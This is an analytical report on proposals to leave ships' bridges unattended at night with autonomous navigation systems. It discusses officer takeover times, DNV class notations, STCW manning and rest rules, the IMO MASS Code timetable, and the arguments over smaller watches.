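Takeover time should run until the officer understands the situation, not just until they reach the bridge, which is easier to measure. The average is a poor guide. If nine officers are ready in six minutes and a tenth takes 20, the average is 7.4 minutes, but the tenth officer would be too late to avoid the boat. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of takeovers meet the time limit, 59 in a row would have to meet it. Ten officers could provide these if each answered six calls during a trial.

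In 2019, DNV GL (now DNV) included among its proposed risk controls that operators must be "capable of mustering at the bridge when required". Testing this requires a time limit, which should be based on the detection range of the least visible vessel the ship may meet.

Planted failures are best suited to a simulator, where the comparison groups proposed earlier can be used. A sea trial can add some realism if a second officer knows about the fault and is ready to intervene. The test should also include nights with no fault, or officers will learn to expect one.

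Calling the officer earlier gives them more time to take over but produces more false alarms. Under the Code, each situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable, and alerts should help the operator decide what to do. Before anyone leaves the bridge, owners could measure the alert load by running the system during ordinary watches and recording when it would have called the officer. An officer called five times a night would be little better rested than one on watch, and might be worse off.

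A provisional certificate would allow a more realistic trial. The officer on call would sleep in the cabin and answer real calls, while a second officer and a look-out kept an ordinary watch, intervened only if they had to, and recorded any vessel the system missed. This would cost more than a normal watch, but it would test the arrangement with real sleep and real traffic without relying on it for safety. The owner and flag state should agree on the pass marks beforehand, because they may be tempted to accept whatever result an expensive trial produces.

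Performance after months of use is the hardest to fit into the approval process. Annual surveys under the Code can include operational records, so surveyors could compare officers' response times with those from the first trial. However, the Code requires the ship to keep its data for only 30 days. A surveyor might therefore examine the last month without learning how the officers' habits had changed since the previous survey. Keeping a small record of calls, response times and takeovers for the life of the certificate would make the comparison possible and cost little.

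### What classification societies ask for

Classification societies turn general principles into rules for particular ships. A notation is a label in a ship's class records showing that the ship meets additional requirements. DNV's Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) notations, which took effect in January 2025, cover navigation, engineering, safety and operations, and indicate how each function works and where people control it.

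DNV gives the example notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) for a ship whose navigation system provides decision support (DS) on some parts of the voyage and works under supervised autonomy (SA) on others. HC, or hybrid control, means that people can control the ship both on board and from elsewhere. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* compares decision support to a co-pilot whose advice the operator may reject. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors its planned actions and can stop it.

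This is far more informative than IMO's degrees of autonomy because it distinguishes a system that recommends a turn from one that makes it. But the notation in the example covers both, so a relieving officer cannot tell from it which mode is on that night.

To earn a notation, a ship must go through a risk-based process and meet a set of functional requirements. Among other things, it must be able to respond to abnormal events and to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. DNV's aim, much like the Code's, is for these ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones. DNV engineer Are Jørgensen says the risk-based part is deliberately broad because fixed requirements cannot cover every new concept. He also notes that people on conventional ships often cause incidents but can stop small ones from becoming catastrophes.

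DNV includes human factors in its verification, according to Autonomous Ship Conference's *Making autonomous ships safe* (2025), a summary of a DNV talk. DNV also has a competence standard for operators in remote-control centres, with a scheme for training, assessing and certifying them, as reported in Marine Link's *DNV Publishes Standards for Remote Control Vessel Operators* (2021). But a certificate of competence is evidence of what an operator can do on the day of the assessment, not of how well the same person supervises a reliable system six months later.

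DNV's public introduction to the notations does not mention a maximum takeover time, a limit on calls per night or a repeat test after months of use. Such limits may appear in the detailed rules or in the documents for a particular ship. An owner who plans to rely on an officer on call should ask for them in writing.

Regulators have good reason not to set one takeover time for all ships. Giving officers ten minutes to take over may be fine on a ship with long-range detection in an empty ocean, but far too long on one that detects small boats at three miles. A rule could instead require every applicant to state the time available, show how long officers take and explain what the ship does if they are late. Designers would still be free to choose their equipment, but it would be harder for them to hide a weak assumption about people.

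DNV expects its rules to become more detailed as it gains experience. The first ships will provide that experience, so flag states should insist that these ships record how officers respond as well as how the sensors perform.

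## The rules on reducing a watch, and the dispute over them

An owner needs the flag state's agreement to leave the bridge empty or stand down the look-out, even if the system has done well in tests. The flag state is the country that registers the ship, and several treaties limit what it may agree to. Governments wrote most of those limits before any merchant ship carried software that could recognise another vessel.

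### How a ship's crew is set

SOLAS regulation V/14 requires each flag state to decide a minimum crew for each ship by a transparent procedure. No treaty sets a minimum crew size for all merchant ships. The flag state must also issue a minimum safe manning document, which lists how many people the ship needs in each rank and which certificates they must hold.

The owner first proposes a crew size. IMO's resolution A.1047(27) on safe manning lists what the flag state should weigh, including the ship's size, its trade, how often it calls at ports, how the crew maintains it and how automated it is. Automation has therefore long been a legitimate reason to ask for a smaller crew. But the crew must also be able to moor the ship, fight a fire, launch the lifeboats and care for the injured, so a rating may still be needed for these duties even if a camera takes over the look-out.

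The rules on rest set another limit. The STCW Code requires watchkeepers to have ten hours' rest in every 24 and 77 in any seven days, with some exceptions. That leaves up to 91 hours a week for work. Three officers who share the bridge equally each stand 56 hours of watches a week and can work another 35. If a small ship has only a master and a mate to share the bridge, each stands 84 hours, and one bad day in port can use up the seven left for cargo, port calls and paperwork.

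By the same rough arithmetic, twelve hours of darkness a night require 84 hours of look-out duty a week, nearly the most that one person may legally work. Software that replaced the night look-out would therefore reduce the crew by about one rating per ship, provided that person was not needed for a mooring party or fire team.

### Alone on the bridge, by day and by night

Under the STCW Code, an officer who acts as sole look-out by day must first assess the situation "on each such occasion", so a company cannot replace that assessment with a standing order. The officer must consider, among other factors, the attention needed when navigating in or near a traffic separation scheme, according to the text reprinted by the US Coast Guard's National Maritime Center.

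Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told masters long before its 2025 safety notice that they "ought not to" use the officer as the sole look-out in the dark.

Regulation VIII/2 of the STCW Convention separately requires the officer of the watch to be physically present at all times on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. An owner allowed to send the look-out below at night would therefore still need an officer awake on the bridge. Sending the officer below as well would be a much larger legal step.

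### The trials of the 1990s

Some governments and owners tried to change the night rule thirty years ago. Radar could already plot other ships automatically, and designers had begun to lay out bridges so that one person could reach everything. In 1991 IMO issued guidelines, MSC/Circ.566, for trials in which the officer acted as sole look-out in darkness.

Governments were divided from the start. IMO dropped the trials under pressure from several member states, then decided to continue them until the end of 1997, according to MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, a trade report from the time. Member states were then to evaluate the results and reconsider whether to amend the STCW Convention, but they never made the amendment. IMO also issued two further circulars, MSC/Circ.733 in 1996 and MSC/Circ.867 in 1998, which supporters of new trials regard as a ban.

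Accounts of the trials cover the dispute in more detail than the results, and there seems to be no readily available count of the vessels that lone officers missed. Even trials without an accident would have settled little. Suppose that 30 ships took part for three years without a collision. By the method used earlier for ships in service, those 90 ship-years would rule out only a rate worse than one collision in 30 ship-years. Opponents could fairly call that inadequate, and owners could fairly reply that no trial they could afford would satisfy their opponents.

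The Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, have since asked IMO to revoke all three circulars so that trials can resume. AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials* reports that the Finnish company Groke Technologies supports the request. Groke makes equipment that helps with look-out, so it would gain from the circulars' repeal.

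Opponents say that nobody has shown a lone officer with modern sensors to be safe at night, but the ban on trials prevents anyone from showing it. This is the best argument for lifting the ban. The risk of a trial is also manageable, because a second person can stay on the bridge and step in if necessary. Allowing trials would not commit anyone to allowing lone watches at night. But governments would need to agree beforehand on what result would count as success, and the history of the 1990s suggests that this is the harder part.

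### Whether a camera can keep a look-out

Whether sensors can replace a human look-out under Rule 5 of the COLREGs is a question of interpretation that no trial can answer. On a literal reading, the "sight and hearing" the rule requires are human senses, and everything else belongs to the "available means" that supplement them. On this reading, a ship with nobody looking or listening breaks the rule, however good its sensors are.

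The other reading starts from the purpose of the rule, which is a full appraisal of the situation. The drafters named sight and hearing because in 1972 nothing else could provide one. Existing law gives this reading some support, because it already accepts hearing through a microphone. On ships with a fully enclosed bridge, SOLAS normally requires a sound reception system, which uses microphones to let the officer hear other ships' signals and tell where they come from.

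In that arrangement, though, an officer is still listening, so it is a much stronger precedent for having a person watch a camera picture, perhaps from another room or from shore, than for having software analyse the picture while everyone sleeps. Governments could settle the question by amending Rule 5 or agreeing on how to interpret it. Otherwise a court will probably have to decide it after a collision, with the owner arguing that a system that failed to detect a vessel was keeping a proper look-out.

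The MASS Code does not resolve the question. It tells ships to comply with the COLREGs and gives them no privilege over conventional ships.

### What the MASS Code changes

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 for governments that choose to use it. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, but not high-speed craft or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage. The Code does not cover passenger ships, so it would not apply to the ferry among Japan's four autonomous vessels.

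The Code applies only to ships with systems for autonomous or remote operation, and only if the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. "Enhanced automation" alone does not qualify, so the Code generally does not cover a system that only advises. A ship with an empty bridge clearly requires rules beyond the existing ones. The position is less clear for a system that steers while an officer watches, because the flag state may decide that the existing rules are sufficient.

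The Code does not simply permit an empty bridge. Its chapter on watchkeeping allows people on shore to keep a watch or share one with the crew, but it has no bridge equivalent of the engineer on call. Several of its provisions would also be hard to meet with an officer asleep in a cabin.

| What the Code asks for | What it means for an empty bridge |
|---|---|
| The minimum crew takes account of degraded operation, fallback states and emergencies | An owner cannot base the number on quiet nights |
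| Watch duties are designed "to maintain operational attentiveness" | Somebody has to explain how an officer on call stays attentive |
| Those managing the ship are "always able and prepared" to take over without risk to the task | This is hard to square with deep sleep |
| They get ample time and information to understand the situation first | The ship needs early detection, or must act safely by itself |
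| The master receives alerts at all times | A call could wake two people |
| An override takes effect immediately and is independent of the system it controls | Software cannot be the only route to the helm |

The master's position changes least. The master must be on board whenever anyone else is, and must approve any voyage plan, or change to one, before the software uses it. A human master also remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, and so could have to answer for a turn the system made while both the master and the officer on call were asleep. The Code requires that the master can intervene when necessary, but a sleeping master may not know to intervene if the system gives no alert.

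Under the Code, flag states may treat a remote operations centre as a "directly associated location" to the bridge, which offers a way round the rule on physical presence for people on shore. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, which covers the meeting that adopted the Code, records one delegation's objection that there is too little experience of such centres to decide this, and that the text should not change existing requirements for bridge watches. The delegation accepted that people may read the text differently. Nothing in the Code supports an owner's extending the idea to an officer's cabin with a chart display.

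### The timetable

The voluntary Code is meant as a rehearsal for a binding one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Voluntary Code takes effect |
| 14 to 18 December 2026 | Maritime Safety Committee works on a plan for gathering experience |
| 2028 | Drafting of the mandatory Code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption, with a new SOLAS chapter |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force |

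IMO (2026) calls the period between the two codes an experience-building phase. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how. That discussion moved to the committee's next session, MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). As of early December, the session has decided nothing. Its draft task list includes a reporting form, the design of a data repository and precise requests to the other IMO bodies that will review the Code.

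The form matters because, if owners report only hours of use and accidents, the mandatory Code will rest on the kind of figures that manufacturers already publish. Even 100 ships could not supply enough ship-years before 2030 to establish the collision rate. Response times, the number of calls per night and the vessels that the system missed would be far more informative over such a short period. Saudi Arabia had proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, which the committee postponed to the same phase.

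Several delegations considered the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group called 2032 ambitious but kept it, accepting that the 2030 target for adoption may need another look. The industry group One Sea wants strict deadlines so that the mandatory Code is not delayed. Another view was that the quality of the rules should take priority over the 2030 date. There is little evidence about officers on call, so a late code seems less risky than one that locks in a weak standard for decades.

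Rules on training and watches will take longer still. The committee chose to put general provisions in the voluntary Code first, then issue guidance during the experience-building phase, and set binding standards later. Meanwhile, IMO is revising the whole STCW Convention and Code. INTERCARGO (2026), an association of dry-cargo shipowners, reports that the first phase of that review found 416 gaps, and that governments and organisations submitted more than 160 papers for the February 2026 meeting that took up the drafting.

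That drafting currently concerns the training of deck and engine officers. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* (2026) lists questions such as whether simulator training can replace part of a cadet's sea time and how much navigation by the stars officers still need. The answers will affect the skills that officers bring to supervision. Work on fatigue and hours of rest is less advanced. The sub-committee has drawn up a preliminary list of documents to study, and a correspondence group will continue until the next session in 2027. Governments may therefore have to judge smaller watches before they agree whether the present rest rules work.

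### Polaris and the first test case

The most concrete plan for an empty bridge is the "conditional unmanned bridge" that Avikus is studying with Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS. The four signed an agreement in June 2026 covering one of Polaris's ore carriers, which has a capacity of 325,000 tonnes. Such ships are a sensible place to start because they spend much of their time far from land.

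ABS (2026) gives no limits yet for the traffic, visibility or distance from land that would count as low-risk; finding them is part of the study. Polaris will use records from its own ships, including how quickly crews respond, to "quantitatively define the boundary between human and automated operations". Avikus will specify the navigation system, and the shipyard will work out how the ship's design has to change. ABS will review safety and list the gaps between the concept and the current rules.

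Polaris's records come from ships with an officer on the bridge, so they can show only how long a master takes to arrive after a call from an officer who already understands the situation. An officer woken by software would find nobody there to explain the traffic, so the study needs its own measurements of that case.

ABS describes its review as independent, although it is also one of the four parties to the project. Classification societies often both advise on a design and assess it, and ABS's expertise is useful here. Still, the flag state should have someone outside the project check the assumptions about people.

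The project is at an early stage. Its promised outputs are a technical publication and a list of missing technology for the companies' development plans. The announcement reports no approvals. Before the bridge could be empty at sea, the owner would need at least the following:

- the flag state's acceptance of the concept, followed by the testing and certification described in the previous section;
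- a lawful answer to the STCW rule that the officer must be present, which a voluntary code cannot cancel;
- a reading of Rule 5 that the flag state is prepared to defend;
- a new manning document, if the crew is to shrink.

Regulation I/13 of the STCW Convention may provide a route for the second item. It lets a flag state authorise trials of automated systems in place of the usual arrangements, if they offer at least the same safety. The flag state must give IMO details six months ahead, and ships may not run the trial in the waters of a coastal state that objects. That restriction would seldom matter on the high seas.

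Polaris has not said it will cut its crew, but The Maritime Executive describes the project as an early test of whether the technology can reduce labour hours as well as improve safety. An operator could use the saved hours to give the crew more rest, do more maintenance or cut the payroll, and most of the dispute is about which of these to do.

### The case for smaller watches

People who want smaller watches can argue that the present ones sometimes work badly. The officer on NCL Salten fell asleep, most of the navigators in the Newcastle experiment missed a drifting compass, and the MAIB's chief inspector wants a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. If watching an empty ocean for four hours exhausts officers and does little to keep them alert, a law that requires it preserves a routine that adds little to safety. An officer who slept through those hours would be fresher for a strait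 the next day.

Officers are also in short supply, and ships that cannot find good ones will sail with worse or tired ones. The comparison should therefore be with the crews ships actually have, not with an ideal crew.

Both arguments are serious, but they conflict. If software let an ocean-going ship leave its bridge empty for eight hours each night, the freed hours could make its officers less tired or make one of them unnecessary.

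| Arrangement | Hours on watch per officer per day | Nights on call |
|---|---|---|
| Three officers, bridge always attended | 8 | None |
| Three officers, bridge empty for eight hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | One in three |
| Two officers, bridge empty for eight hours | 8 | One in two |
| Two officers, conditions too poor to leave the bridge | 12 | None |

Everyone gets more rest if there are three officers, but if there are two, each stands as many hours of watch as before and is also on call every other night. In a week of fog or heavy traffic, when the work is hardest, both go back to 84 hours of watches each. An owner can honestly claim either less fatigue or fewer officers, but not both, and should have to say which one the application is for.

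The ships that most need relief also differ from those that could get it first. The two-watch ships with the most tired officers tend to work short coastal routes among fishing boats and ferries. It is easiest to leave the bridge empty on an ore carrier in mid-ocean, but that ship has three officers sharing the watches and is probably among those that need relief least. Japan's programme is aimed at coastal ships, where the problem is more urgent but technically harder.

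### The case against

Opponents argue first that a look-out performs unwritten duties, such as noticing that the officer has fallen asleep or doubting the screen when the officer does not. On both NCL Salten and Solong, the watch alarm was off and there was no second person on the bridge. A ship that drops the look-out because it has an alarm and a camera depends on nobody disabling either of them, and past accidents give little reason to trust that nobody will.

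The next objection is that a smaller crew may not be able to handle an emergency. In mid-ocean, outside help can be days away, so the crew has to fight a fire on its own. Suppose a ship needs two teams of four to attack a fire, two people on the bridge, two in the engine control room and two to prepare the lifeboats, which makes 14 people. A crew of 17 could lose three people to injury or smoke and still fill every post, while a crew of 14 could not lose anyone. Better collision-avoidance software doesn't change how many people these tasks need, so a flag state might accept the software and still refuse a smaller crew.

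Reducing the watch also harms maintenance, though less visibly, because the ratings who keep look-out at night also chip rust, grease winches and check lifeboat gear. Cameras and thermal sensors add more equipment to clean and repair. The Code allows qualified people to monitor faults remotely, but someone on board still has to do physical work such as cleaning salt off lenses.

Seafarers' unions raise jobs and safety together, and most respondents to the Nautilus Federation's 2018 survey feared for both. Their worry about safety concerned ships with nobody on board, so it has little bearing on an ore carrier with a full crew asleep below. The worry about jobs is harder to dismiss, because the look-outs whom software would replace are mostly ratings, who are already in surplus. At IMO in May, the Cook Islands asked how the organisation would secure a "just and equitable transition" for seafarers,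 particularly those from developing countries, and said that the Code gave the human element too little consideration. Although a threat to jobs is not evidence that a system is unsafe, it gives crews a reason to distrust trials whose success would put them out of work, and those trials depend on crews reporting faults honestly.

The strongest objection is that a smaller crew saves money from the first month, while evidence of harm may take thousands of ship-years to appear. Flag states also compete for ships, so one that grants a low minimum crew puts pressure on the rest. The Code offers a partial check, since a ship's certificate lapses when it changes flag and the new state must make its own assessment. An owner therefore cannot carry a lenient approval to a stricter register, but can still choose a lenient register and stay there.

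### The tools without the cuts

A middle group wants to adopt the software and keep the present crew. Torsten Pedersen, who led Seaspan's rollout, takes roughly this view. The Nautical Institute has found that seafarers do not resist technology itself, and several speakers at IMO also wanted people to remain central in every mode of operation.

Fuel savings weaken the usual objection that no owner will pay for both the system and a full watch. Suppose a large ship burns 12,500 tonnes of fuel a year at $500 a tonne, and a rating costs $30,000 a year. A 4 per cent saving is then worth $250,000 a year, or the cost of about eight ratings. The prices are invented and the percentage comes from Avikus's chief executive, but if that percentage is even half right, the system can pay for itself without taking anyone off the watch.

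Keeping the full crew while the evidence accumulates leaves someone on board to catch what the software misses, though it does not remove complacency and may give the look-out even less to do. The Code allows a flag state to attach conditions to a ship's operation, so the state could let the owner use the system at once but require the full watch for the first two years. It could then consider a smaller crew only after seeing the records of missed vessels, calls and response times. Owners who are confident in their systems would pay two extra years of wages, but they would also have the data that the supporters of the 1990s trials lacked when they asked governments to change the rule.
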